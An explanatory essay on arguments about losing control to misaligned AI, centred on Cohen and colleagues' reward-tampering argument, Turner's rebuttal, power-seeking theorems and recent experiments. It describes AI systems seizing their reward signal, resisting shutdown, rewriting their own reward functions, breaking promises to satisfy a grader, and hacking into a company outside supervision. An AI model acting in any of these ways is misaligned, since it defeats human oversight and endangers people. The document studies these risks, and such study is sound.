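# Could humans control a misaligned AI that outmatches them? The argument, the objections and the estimates of extinction risk

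## The claim that humans would lose, and the steps it depends on

Researchers disagree about whether humans could keep control of an AI system that outmatched them at planning, science and persuasion and pursued goals nobody intended. Some expect that humans would lose and everyone would die. Others think such a contest would never arise, or that humans would win it. Michael K. Cohen, then a doctoral student in engineering at Oxford, gave the best-known statement of the pessimistic view in September 2022, when he told Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that anyone competing with "something capable of outfoxing you at every turn" should not expect to win.

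Cohen was talking about *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, which AI Magazine, a peer-reviewed journal, had published at the end of August. In it, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analysed an idealised agent that learns its goal from a reward, a number it receives as feedback and learns to increase. They argued that such an agent might take over the process that delivers the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Their argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Motherboard mistakenly explained the argument in terms of generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes pictures and another grades them.

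Press coverage also left out the conditions. Cohen had written on Twitter that an existential catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely" under the conditions the paper identified, and he and his co-authors had called almost all of their assumptions "contestable or conceivably avoidable". The headline of Tangermann's article for Futurism, *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will “Likely” Annihilate Humankind*, includes the "likely" but not the conditions. The remark about being outfoxed, which people quote from the episode, is itself one of the assumptions and needs its own defence. Cohen and Hutter stated this assumption openly in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, where they reached their conclusion by "assuming sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in head-to-head competitions".

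The work was not DeepMind's either, although Motherboard's headline began with the words "Google Deepmind Researcher". Marcus Hutter worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and was an honorary professor at the Australian National University. The journal listed both affiliations. DeepMind told Motherboard that it "was not involved in this work", that Hutter had contributed only in his university role, and that the listing was an error. Cohen also asked for a correction. Motherboard added an update to the article. In a follow-up, *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, it explained that it corrects headlines only for factual errors, and Hutter did work at DeepMind. DeepMind declined to say whether it agreed with the paper's conclusions.

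### Terms

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse. It need not be malicious or conscious. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and persuasion. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every human.

Three outcomes are easy to confuse. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Extinction is the death of every human. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment.

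Suppose that AI systems come to run the world's power grids, factories and armies, and one day stop accepting instructions. At that point, humans have lost control. If engineers regain control a year later, the episode was only a loss of control. If the systems keep everyone fed and housed but people never again decide anything important, it is an existential catastrophe without extinction. Humans go extinct if the systems take the farmland and electricity for their own purposes and everyone starves.

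People in the field also use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. Stated values range from almost 0% to almost 100%, and people differ on what counts as doom and the period their estimate covers. Two people who both say 10% may disagree sharply if one means extinction by 2035 and the other means permanent disempowerment by 2100.

### Where the idea came from

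The expectation that machines would take over is about as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 lecture Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computing, supposed that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. It is debatable how seriously he meant this. *Irony with a Point*, a journal article that reprints the passage, treats it as irony with a serious purpose. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark Turing made that year, which, like the lecture passage, does not mention anyone dying. Turing thought people might keep the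 machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled as a species.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that when a machine works through its data faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He began with checkers programs that adjusted how they weighed the features of a position by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener thought people could probably understand any such machine eventually, but they might not do so until long after it had finished its task. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production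 six months earlier.

Wiener concluded from this that if people start something they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". AI safety researchers still repeat this rule. Doubting that superintelligence is coming does not answer his argument, because he thought speed alone could make a machine dangerous. He expected the brain to stay better than the machine at some level "for a long time at least".

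The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, gave the reason for expecting a wide gap in ability. Muehlhauser (2012) found an early version of it in a 1959 text, where Good wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". Good (1966) then defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design its own successor, the successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Nevertheless, Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one soon.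 He also forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, a prediction quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* that turned out to be wrong.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to shape the modern form of the worry. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he observed that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans dominate because they have cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He argued that humanity's fate would come to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, later named this the gorilla problem. In Campanella's (2024) account of the story behind the name, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage some ten million years ago,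 and humans now control the planet even though the two species still share almost 98% of their genes.

The gorilla comparison supports the idea that a large advantage in intelligence can bring power over another species. It is weaker as an argument about extinction, because gorillas still exist. Russell responds to that point in his IEEE Spectrum essay, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, by adding the species that humans have already wiped out and noting that chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. A larger difference, which Bostrom himself pointed out, is that gorillas had no say in what humans would be like, whereas people design AI systems and so get to make the first move.

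### The argument in five steps

Put together, these strands make an argument with five steps. Each has informed opponents.

1. AI becomes far more capable than humans. The technology writer Kevin Kelly denies that "smarter than a human" means anything, since intelligence has many dimensions.
2. Its goals conflict with ours. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless people program one in.
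3. The two sides compete for the same things. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems with rights to own property and make contracts could gain more from trade than from conflict.
4. The more capable side wins. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that capability does not turn into power by itself, and that people can limit how much power AI systems get.
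5. The losers die. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks that an AI takeover could well leave survivors, partly because keeping humans alive would cost so little.

Cohen's remark is the fourth step. He based the third on the fact that resources are finite, and told Motherboard that in a world with infinite resources he would be "extremely uncertain" about the outcome. He and Hutter based the fifth on the argument that an agent that used all available energy to protect its reward would leave none for growing food.

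If Kelly's objection worked, the argument could not get started. Russell replies in IEEE Spectrum that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even on human tests such as recalling strings of digits. By Kelly's standard, humans are then not smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still have power over them. This reply seems right as far as it goes, because the argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, only a large enough advantage in the abilities that decide a conflict. But the argument then depends more on its fourth step, where someone has to say which abilities those are and whether a lead in them is enough.

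The argument reaches extinction only if all five steps hold, so moderate doubt about each step makes the conclusion much less likely. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 33% for the whole chain. At 50% per step, the result is about 3%. These figures cover only this route to extinction, so the total risk from AI could be higher. A reader who rejects only the fifth step still accepts that humans would lose to a system whose goals conflict with theirs. If that defeat is permanent, it is an existential catastrophe even if people survive.

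The most prominent public endorsement of this worry does not commit its signatories to these steps. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including more than 100 professors of AI, the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter. The statement gives no mechanism, date or probability, so someone who thinks the risk is 1% could sign it as readily as someone who thinks it is 90%. The signatures are good evidence that serious people worry about extinction, but they lend little support to any particular account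 of how it would happen.

Critics replied that companies profit when the public believes their products are immensely powerful, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI does now. Khadijah Abdurahman, a Columbia University researcher who studies algorithms in the child welfare system, had already made the second point to Motherboard about Cohen's paper, and said that fear of a superintelligent AI "seems like a fear of God". These objections concern motive and priority, and even if they are correct, all five steps could still hold.

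AI systems in late 2026 have partly completed the first step. According to an AFP report that Gulf News carried in September, the newest models have unprecedented hacking abilities, and OpenAI's technology, operating outside human supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody prominent on either side of the argument claims that present systems could carry out the last two steps. Russell told AFP that existential fears are not about current systems, and Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called the situation "still controllable". Russell considers human misuse, such as a terrorist attack planned with AI, the greater risk for the next year or two.

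## Why an advanced agent might take control of its own reward

People have to tell an AI system what they want through some kind of signal, and Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable enough system may decide to take control of that signal. This doesn't require human error, since the problem arises in their central example even though people know exactly how good the world is and report it truthfully. This is one of several routes to a dangerous AI, and it concerns machines far more capable than any that exist.

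### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent uses its past actions, observations and rewards to choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary for the general public, compares the agent to a dog working out what earns a treat.

Programmers give a chess program the rules, so it can calculate exactly how each move will change the board. Nobody can write down the rules of the real world, so an agent that works there has to learn how its actions lead to reward. The paper is about agents of this kind.

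The obvious alternative to reward is to give the agent its goal in words. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen replied that a sentence is not a procedure for choosing actions. He had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into such a procedure, though he did not call it impossible. Today's chatbots follow written instructions very well, but developers still trained them to do so partly by rewarding good answers.

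### The box and the camera

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. An agent's designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits from the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. They hope the agent will learn which actions raise the number and so make the world better.

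After a while the agent has a long record of actions and rewards, and it needs a theory of where the rewards come from. Two theories fit the record perfectly:

- μdist, the distal (far-off) model: the reward equals the number on the box.
- μprox, the proximal (nearby) model: the reward equals the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same, so the two models predict the same rewards. More data of the ordinary kind doesn't help. By Bayes' rule, the agent's relative confidence in the models after seeing data D is

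P(μprox | D) / P(μdist | D) = [P(D | μprox) / P(D | μdist)] × [P(μprox) / P(μdist)].

The first fraction on the right is 1 as long as both models predict every reward equally well, so the agent's relative confidence in the two models stays where it started, even after a billion observations.

The agent could test μdist against μprox by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. μdist predicts a reward of 0.6, the number on the box, and μprox predicts a reward of 1, the number the camera sees. The reward is 1, which refutes μdist. The test could not have come out the other way, because the agent only ever receives the number the camera sends. No observation can therefore show that the reward depends on the number on the box itself.

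Whether the test is worth running depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose it gives μprox only a 1% chance of being true, and running the test loses it 0.1 points of reward. If μprox is true, the agent can then collect 1 point instead of 0.6 every time. Over the next million rewards, the expected gain is 1% × 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 4,000 points. Over the next five, it is 0.02 points, which is less than the agent loses by running the test.

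Once the agent has run the test, it has no reason to improve the world except where doing so affects what the camera sees. Raising the number on the box from 0.6 to 0.9 might take decades, whereas a sheet of paper with a 1 on it shows the camera a 1 immediately. In the University of Oxford's version, the agent is rewarded when a camera detects a smiling human, so it glues a photograph of one to the lens.

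One of the podcast's hosts suggested training the agent out of this by holding up the paper a few times and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message also has to reach the agent by some physical route. If people press a button to cancel a reward, the agent can adopt a slightly longer version of μprox, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. But he thought enough such additions might make μprox so complicated that the agent never considered it, and he wanted people to look into that.

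### The six assumptions

The argument for tampering, and for what follows it, rests on six assumptions.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as people do. People can think of μprox, so the agent will think of it too.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing what it would gain from finding something out against what that would cost. This gives it a motive to test the two models. Cohen listed it as an assumption because he had himself designed an agent for which it fails.
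3. It has no strong built-in leaning (an "inductive bias") towards μdist. Without this assumption, the agent might dismiss μprox before testing it. A chess program probably would dismiss it: "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler theory than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers to do its job needs little extra to represent μprox.
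4. Testing is cheap. This turns the motive into an actual experiment, and it fails for an agent that cares only about the next few rewards.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it. This is supposed to cover seizing lasting control of the reward, against human resistance if need be.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at a game, if winning is possible. Here the game is control over energy and infrastructure, and the other player is humanity.

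The last assumption is a more formal version of Cohen's remark about being outfoxed at every turn. The first four assumptions imply only that the agent would try to control its reward. The fifth and sixth imply that it would succeed, and the example of the box supports them much less. The fifth is especially favorable to the agent, since it treats our failure to prove something impossible as a reason to think it can be done. That may be sensible caution when designing a safety system, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what will happen.

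### From tampering to human deaths

Putting a paper in front of a camera harms nobody, so the podcast's hosts asked Cohen why the agent wouldn't simply edit the part of its own memory that stores the reward, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. He replied that people would notice and switch the agent off, perhaps the next day, so the edit alone would be a poor way to get high reward for a long time. An agent that looks far enough ahead would also have to make sure that nobody could ever interfere. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) had described the same danger two years earlier, saying that an agent that took over the world could secure its reward by "neutralizing all intelligent threats to it", meaning people.

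The deaths come from what the agent does next to protect the camera. Some threat to the camera always remains, such as a comet strike. Cohen supposed that an agent could raise its chance of receiving maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If the agent would lose the whole million years of reward by failing, this small improvement is worth about 0.9 years of maximal reward on average, and an agent that sees no downside to using energy will take it. The same reasoning applies to each further improvement. More energy can always go into protecting the camera, including the energy people need to grow food.

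When Cohen defended the paper online, one commenter could follow the case for agents intervening in their reward, but could not see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. The commenter has a point, because the six don't include the claim that more energy always adds a little security, or the claim that the agent would keep caring about such tiny improvements in the distant future. Both claims are natural for an agent that maximises total reward without limit. But an agent that discounted later rewards steeply, or that stopped once its reward was secure enough, could glue the photograph to its camera without taking the farmland.

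The hosts also raised the possibility that several powerful agents could keep one another in check. Cohen thought the guards would have the same weakness as the agent they guarded. If a more advanced agent offered to secure maximal reward for all of them, they would have no reason to refuse. If two agents were evenly matched, he expected them to cooperate and leave humans out, because a comet shield would protect both their rewards. This argument is persuasive if every guard maximises reward, but weak if training produces machines that care about something else.

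### Does training produce agents that want reward?

According to Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an advanced agent usually wouldn't take control of its own reward. Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, published the essay shortly before Cohen's paper. He argued that people misunderstand reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it but does not by itself make the learner want reward.

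His first example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to that reward, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". The brain would strengthen thoughts about reward only if the person had been having them.

Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting trash and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button exists. If it cares about tidying up, it has a good reason not to press the button, because doing so would gradually train it to press the button instead of picking up trash.

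People often reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. Turner answered that evolution selected for people who pass on their genes, yet hardly anyone has that as their goal in life. Training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward during training, such as reaching the bin.

Turner accepted that AIXI, Hutter's mathematically ideal agent, "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. (To wirehead is to stimulate one's own reward directly.) But he denied that real training leads to anything like AIXI. He later added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without giving it a separate model of the world to plan with. Turner and Cohen therefore largely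 agree about the ideal reward maximiser, but disagree about whether anyone will build one.

On Hear This Idea, Cohen replied mainly with the example of an agent that has to play a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must spend its first attempts at each game working out what raises the score, and then do that. It can't rely on habits from earlier games, because the goal keeps changing. Cohen found it hard to believe that a machine could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. He thought "it wants to win at chess" and "it is convinced that reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same machine, but that the second description makes clearer how strong a bias the machine must have.

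He was also unimpressed by the comparison with evolution, which he called a fairly dumb and slow optimiser. Sperm banks have not existed long enough for evolution to change what people want. A learning algorithm with a good model of the world could train on imagined cases like that before they came up.

The video games show that a capable general agent has to keep track of its score and learn what affects it, but not that it would be satisfied with a fake score. Commenters illustrated this with a monk who doesn't take narcotics even though he knows they would feel better than any meditation, and a player who doesn't want points won by cheating. Cohen answered that an agent's reason for pursuing reward doesn't matter, so long as it does pursue it. But the reason does matter here, because a player who plays to compete won't edit the scoreboard, while one who cares only about the displayed number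 will. I don't think argument can settle this.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, thought an AI would probably want control of the button to stop people from using it to change the AI's values. He classed this as seeking power rather than reward. Either way, people would lose their means of correcting the AI. But the AI Pope describes only has to block unwanted changes and has no use for maximal reward over the next million years. His version therefore doesn't imply that the AI would keep expanding its defences, and any danger to human life would have to come from its other goals.

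### What recent experiments show

Developers regularly catch language models cheating on tasks, but not every case supports Cohen's argument. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from the broader category of reward hacking. Reward hacking includes exploiting a badly designed measure, one that works as built but can give a high score to a task done poorly. Wireheading is the narrower case in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. A better measure can fix the first problem, but preventing wireheading requires a system in which the agent cannot tamper with its reward signal. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", another name for exploiting a bad measure, because it suggests that more careful wording would have solved the problem. In the magic box example, the agent covers the camera even though the box measures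 exactly the right thing.

The evidence for tampering by language models is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, found two relevant studies and rated them together as a "consistent weak positive signal". In one, Bondarenko and colleagues reported that reasoning models gamed a task's specification, though the reviewers had doubts about the prompts and how little they varied. In the other, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of environments that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to, in less than 1% of trials in the test environments. Further training against gaming and training to be harmless did not eliminate this behavior. The reviewers noted that such a course of training might never arise naturally.

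Much simpler agents tamper readily when it is easy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes small reinforcement learning agents, not language models, that were rewarded for keeping an internal need satisfied up to a fixed limit. In DoorKey, a task with a locked door, 71 of 80 training runs produced an agent that solved the task. When the agents also had an action that tampered with the reward, only 2 of 80 runs solved it. On a second task, KeyCorridor, all 20 runs succeeded without the tampering action and none succeeded with it, although the experimenters had expected six successes.

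The collapse doesn't settle the disagreement between Turner and Cohen. An agent that keeps trying things at random will eventually press a button within its reach, and the reward will make it press again. Turner had allowed for this, and recommended keeping the button out of reach until the agent understood what pressing it would do. Cohen's agent, by contrast, works out that there is a camera and looks for it, instead of coming across it by chance.

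*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what language models aim at. A model that aims to please its users usually behaves like one that aims to please the grader, the system that scores its answers in training. To tell them apart, the researchers trained models on specially written documents about what the grader rewards, and tested whether changing the documents changed the models' behaviour.

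They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one scenario, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The model often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. Across coding and alignment tasks, the model sided with the grader against users or developers more as training went on. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to hack its rewards, its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences rose from 33% to 86%.

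These results count against the view that reinforcement learning does not train models to seek reward itself. The promise and the task were the same in both conditions. Only the model's information about the grader differed, and its behaviour changed accordingly. Turner himself now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen their thoughts about it.

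However, the experiment falls well short of showing a model that acts on μprox. The models did what they believed the grader wanted but did not take control of the grader, and a model that tries to earn a high score may or may not be willing to fake one. The models also lacked the safety training that companies give their products before release. On present evidence, reinforcement learning can make a language model try to satisfy its grader, but there is little sign that it makes one try to take control of its reward.

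### Designs that might escape

Cohen's paper also suggests ways to avoid its conclusion, since the argument doesn't apply to a design that breaks any one of its assumptions. The simplest way is to give the agent a short horizon. An agent that cares only about reward in the next hour has little to gain from experiments, and would find it hard to take over the world in time. But it would also be useless for much of what people might want from it, such as running a project for a year, and it might find a way to stop the clock that marks the end of the hour.

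Cohen proposed shutting a human operator in a room with the agent. The agent can only display text, sensors end the session if anything seems to be leaking out, and reward stops counting once the operator leaves. The agent might still flatter or manipulate the operator, but it would gain nothing from events outside the room. The drawback is that the agent's work is useful to others only as far as the operator can understand it.

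Another option is to drop reward and train a machine to imitate people. No human has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious error. Cohen told Hear This Idea that ideally everyone would stick with imitation, but an imitator will not do much better than the people it copies. Quantilisation is meant to improve on this slightly by having the machine imitate a person's better actions, for instance by choosing among the top 10% of the things that person might do, as judged by reward.

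If someone turns the setting up too far, the machine can go back to maximising reward. A good imitator's predictions of what a person would do are never certain, so it gives strange actions a small probability, say one in a million. A machine that looks for one-in-a-trillion performances can then pick those actions, including ones no person would ever take.

Cohen's own design is a pessimistic agent that keeps many models of the world consistent with what it has seen, and judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of them predicts. For a radically new plan, at least one model will predict disaster, so the agent avoids it. When every option looks bad, it hands the decision to a human mentor. In theory it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. It can do better, but too much pessimism would leave it with little to offer beyond the mentor's own judgement. When he gave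 the interview, Cohen was having trouble getting a practical version to work. He praised RAMBO, a similar neural-network design by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, who had tested it on fixed sets of recorded data.

Letting the agent infer human goals by watching people act does not obviously help. The agent might conclude that people act to improve their lives. But it might instead conclude that they act to get human-like actions recorded in its machine, since their behaviour reliably has that result too. It might then take over the machine to make sure such actions continue to be recorded.

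### Which assumptions today's agents meet

Today's language-model agents have some of these protections by accident. They learn to imitate human writing before they are trained with reinforcement learning. Most also receive no reward while people are using them, because developers reward the model in training and then release a fixed version. An agent that no longer sees its reward cannot run the test with the paper and the camera, so the assumption that an agent can easily test its reward fails for most agents in use. The assumption could hold during training, but the agent usually works for reward on one task at a time then, which gives it little reason to plan for the distant future.

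The assumptions about reasoning are closer to being true. Language models can discuss graders and reward in detail, so they can presumably think of something like μprox. Højmark and colleagues' results are also evidence against models having a strong bias towards what their developers intended, at least before safety training. It is less clear whether models weigh the value of information sensibly over long periods, which none of these experiments tested.

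Developers have commercial reasons to remove the accidental protections. Cohen expects agents that never see reward after release to be of limited use in some settings. An assistant would be more useful if it kept learning from feedback on the job and worked towards goals over months, but it could then meet all of the first four assumptions. The other two assumptions concern power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI systems can already enter places their developers did not want them to, but breaking into a company is much easier than keeping control of the world's infrastructure while everyone else tries to take it back.

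## Whether humans and AI would have to compete for resources

Cohen's imagined agent takes the farmland because a little more energy always makes its reward a little safer. Many researchers expect the same conflict with an AI that doesn't seek reward, arguing that energy, land and materials are finite and almost any goal requires them. But scarcity alone doesn't cause conflict. Two neighbours who share a well won't compete for the water unless at least one of them wants more than half, and even then that neighbour may do better by buying water than by seizing the well. The argument therefore depends on an AI wanting very large amounts of what humans use, and doing better by taking it than by trading for it.

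### Means that suit almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He expected a system that seeks a goal to try to improve itself, since a better system achieves more. He also expected it to protect itself from harm, keep its goals from being changed and acquire resources.

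Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. These include self-preservation, keeping their present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He combined this thesis with the claim that a machine of any intelligence could have any goal. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π could calculate more of them with more computers. It could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them, because people use the land and electricity those computers would need and might switch the machine off.

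Critics such as LeCun think that expecting an AI to compete with humans for resources projects human ambition onto software. Bostrom answers that nobody has to program in a drive to survive. An AI that can plan and has the goal of calculating π, for example, would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't continue the calculation.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle the question mathematically. Alex Turner, the first author, later argued that training doesn't usually make agents want reward. The paper studied Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a list of possible states, a reward for each state, and rules for how the agent's actions move it between states.

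In a simplified version of their example, the agent chooses between two branches. One leads to Off, a state it can never leave. The other leads to a room with two places, A and B, where it can stay as long as it likes. The agent is patient, so all that matters is where it ends up. The rewards for Off, A and B are 1, 2 and 3, in an unknown order.

| Reward at Off | Reward at A | Reward at B | Best branch |
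|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room |

The room is best in four cases out of six because it has two chances of holding the 3. If the room had 99 places, Off would be best in only one case in 100.

The theorem generalises this count. Roughly, it applies when one branch offers a copy of everything the other offers. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states make the larger branch the better choice as make the smaller one better. In this sense, "most" goals favour keeping options open.

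Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by how well a perfect planner would do from a given state s, averaged over possible rewards:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over possible reward functions. A reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 at Off, where the agent can get only one reward, and 2/3 in the room, where it can choose the better of two.

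Shutdown usually closes off every other option, so most reward functions give a perfect planner a reason to avoid it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) also conjectures, without proof, that far-sighted planners would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Its results concern perfect plans, and it leaves the behaviour that real training produces to future work. Seeking power also isn't always the best plan. In a small environment in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice only a third of the time.

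### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these results fall far short of what the argument for catastrophe needs. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore seek power, and that they would seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. Only the last claim supports the argument, and it doesn't follow from the others. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

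He also denies that counting reward functions tells us how a particular agent will behave. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four actions, 18 make a crime the best choice. That doesn't show that this person is probably a criminal, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the newest version of his critique, Thorstad (2026) makes the same argument about an AI with a reasonable capacity to learn values and reasonably good training data.

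His Dreamland example uses the theorem to challenge the argument that agents would avoid Off because it is only one state. It replaces Off with a huge network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave, and where it does nothing but count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the room, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would behave like this, engineers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep is much the same in every state, then the number of states doesn't matter, and the argument about Off fails too.

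This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. It is weaker against Bostrom's original reasoning, which did not rely on counting states. A machine with a goal in the outside world has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid being switched off, because either would prevent it from achieving that goal.

Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he expects such mistakes to shrink as systems learn from more varied data. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This answer shows moral understanding, but it doesn't show that such understanding would govern what a system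 does under pressure. The version of o3 that broke promises to score well with its grader could presumably also have said that people should keep them. Still, breaking a promise is far less serious than disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that the step from one to the other needs an argument.

A model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) shows that an AI could care slightly about humans and still take their resources. The model divides the universe into regions and gives an agent preferences about each. If the best and worst states of the human region differ in value to the agent by at most c, the agent will move that region's resources elsewhere whenever they would add more than c of value there. Thorstad replies that designers could give the human region a large weight, and the same agent would then bring resources to humans from everywhere else. The model gives no reason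 to expect either a small weight or a large one.

### Desires drawn at random

Thorstad thinks an AI's desires would not be random. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, supposes that they would be, and still finds little support for predicting catastrophe. He reasons that if we can't infer a superintelligence's goals from its intelligence, we should treat its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks which choices it would be more likely to make than by chance.

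He proves that neither option is favoured when there are only two. For example, a machine that loves calculating π might have to choose between carrying on and pausing to turn humanity into computers. The extra computers might help it, but it might also hate the interruption. And a machine that wants only to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

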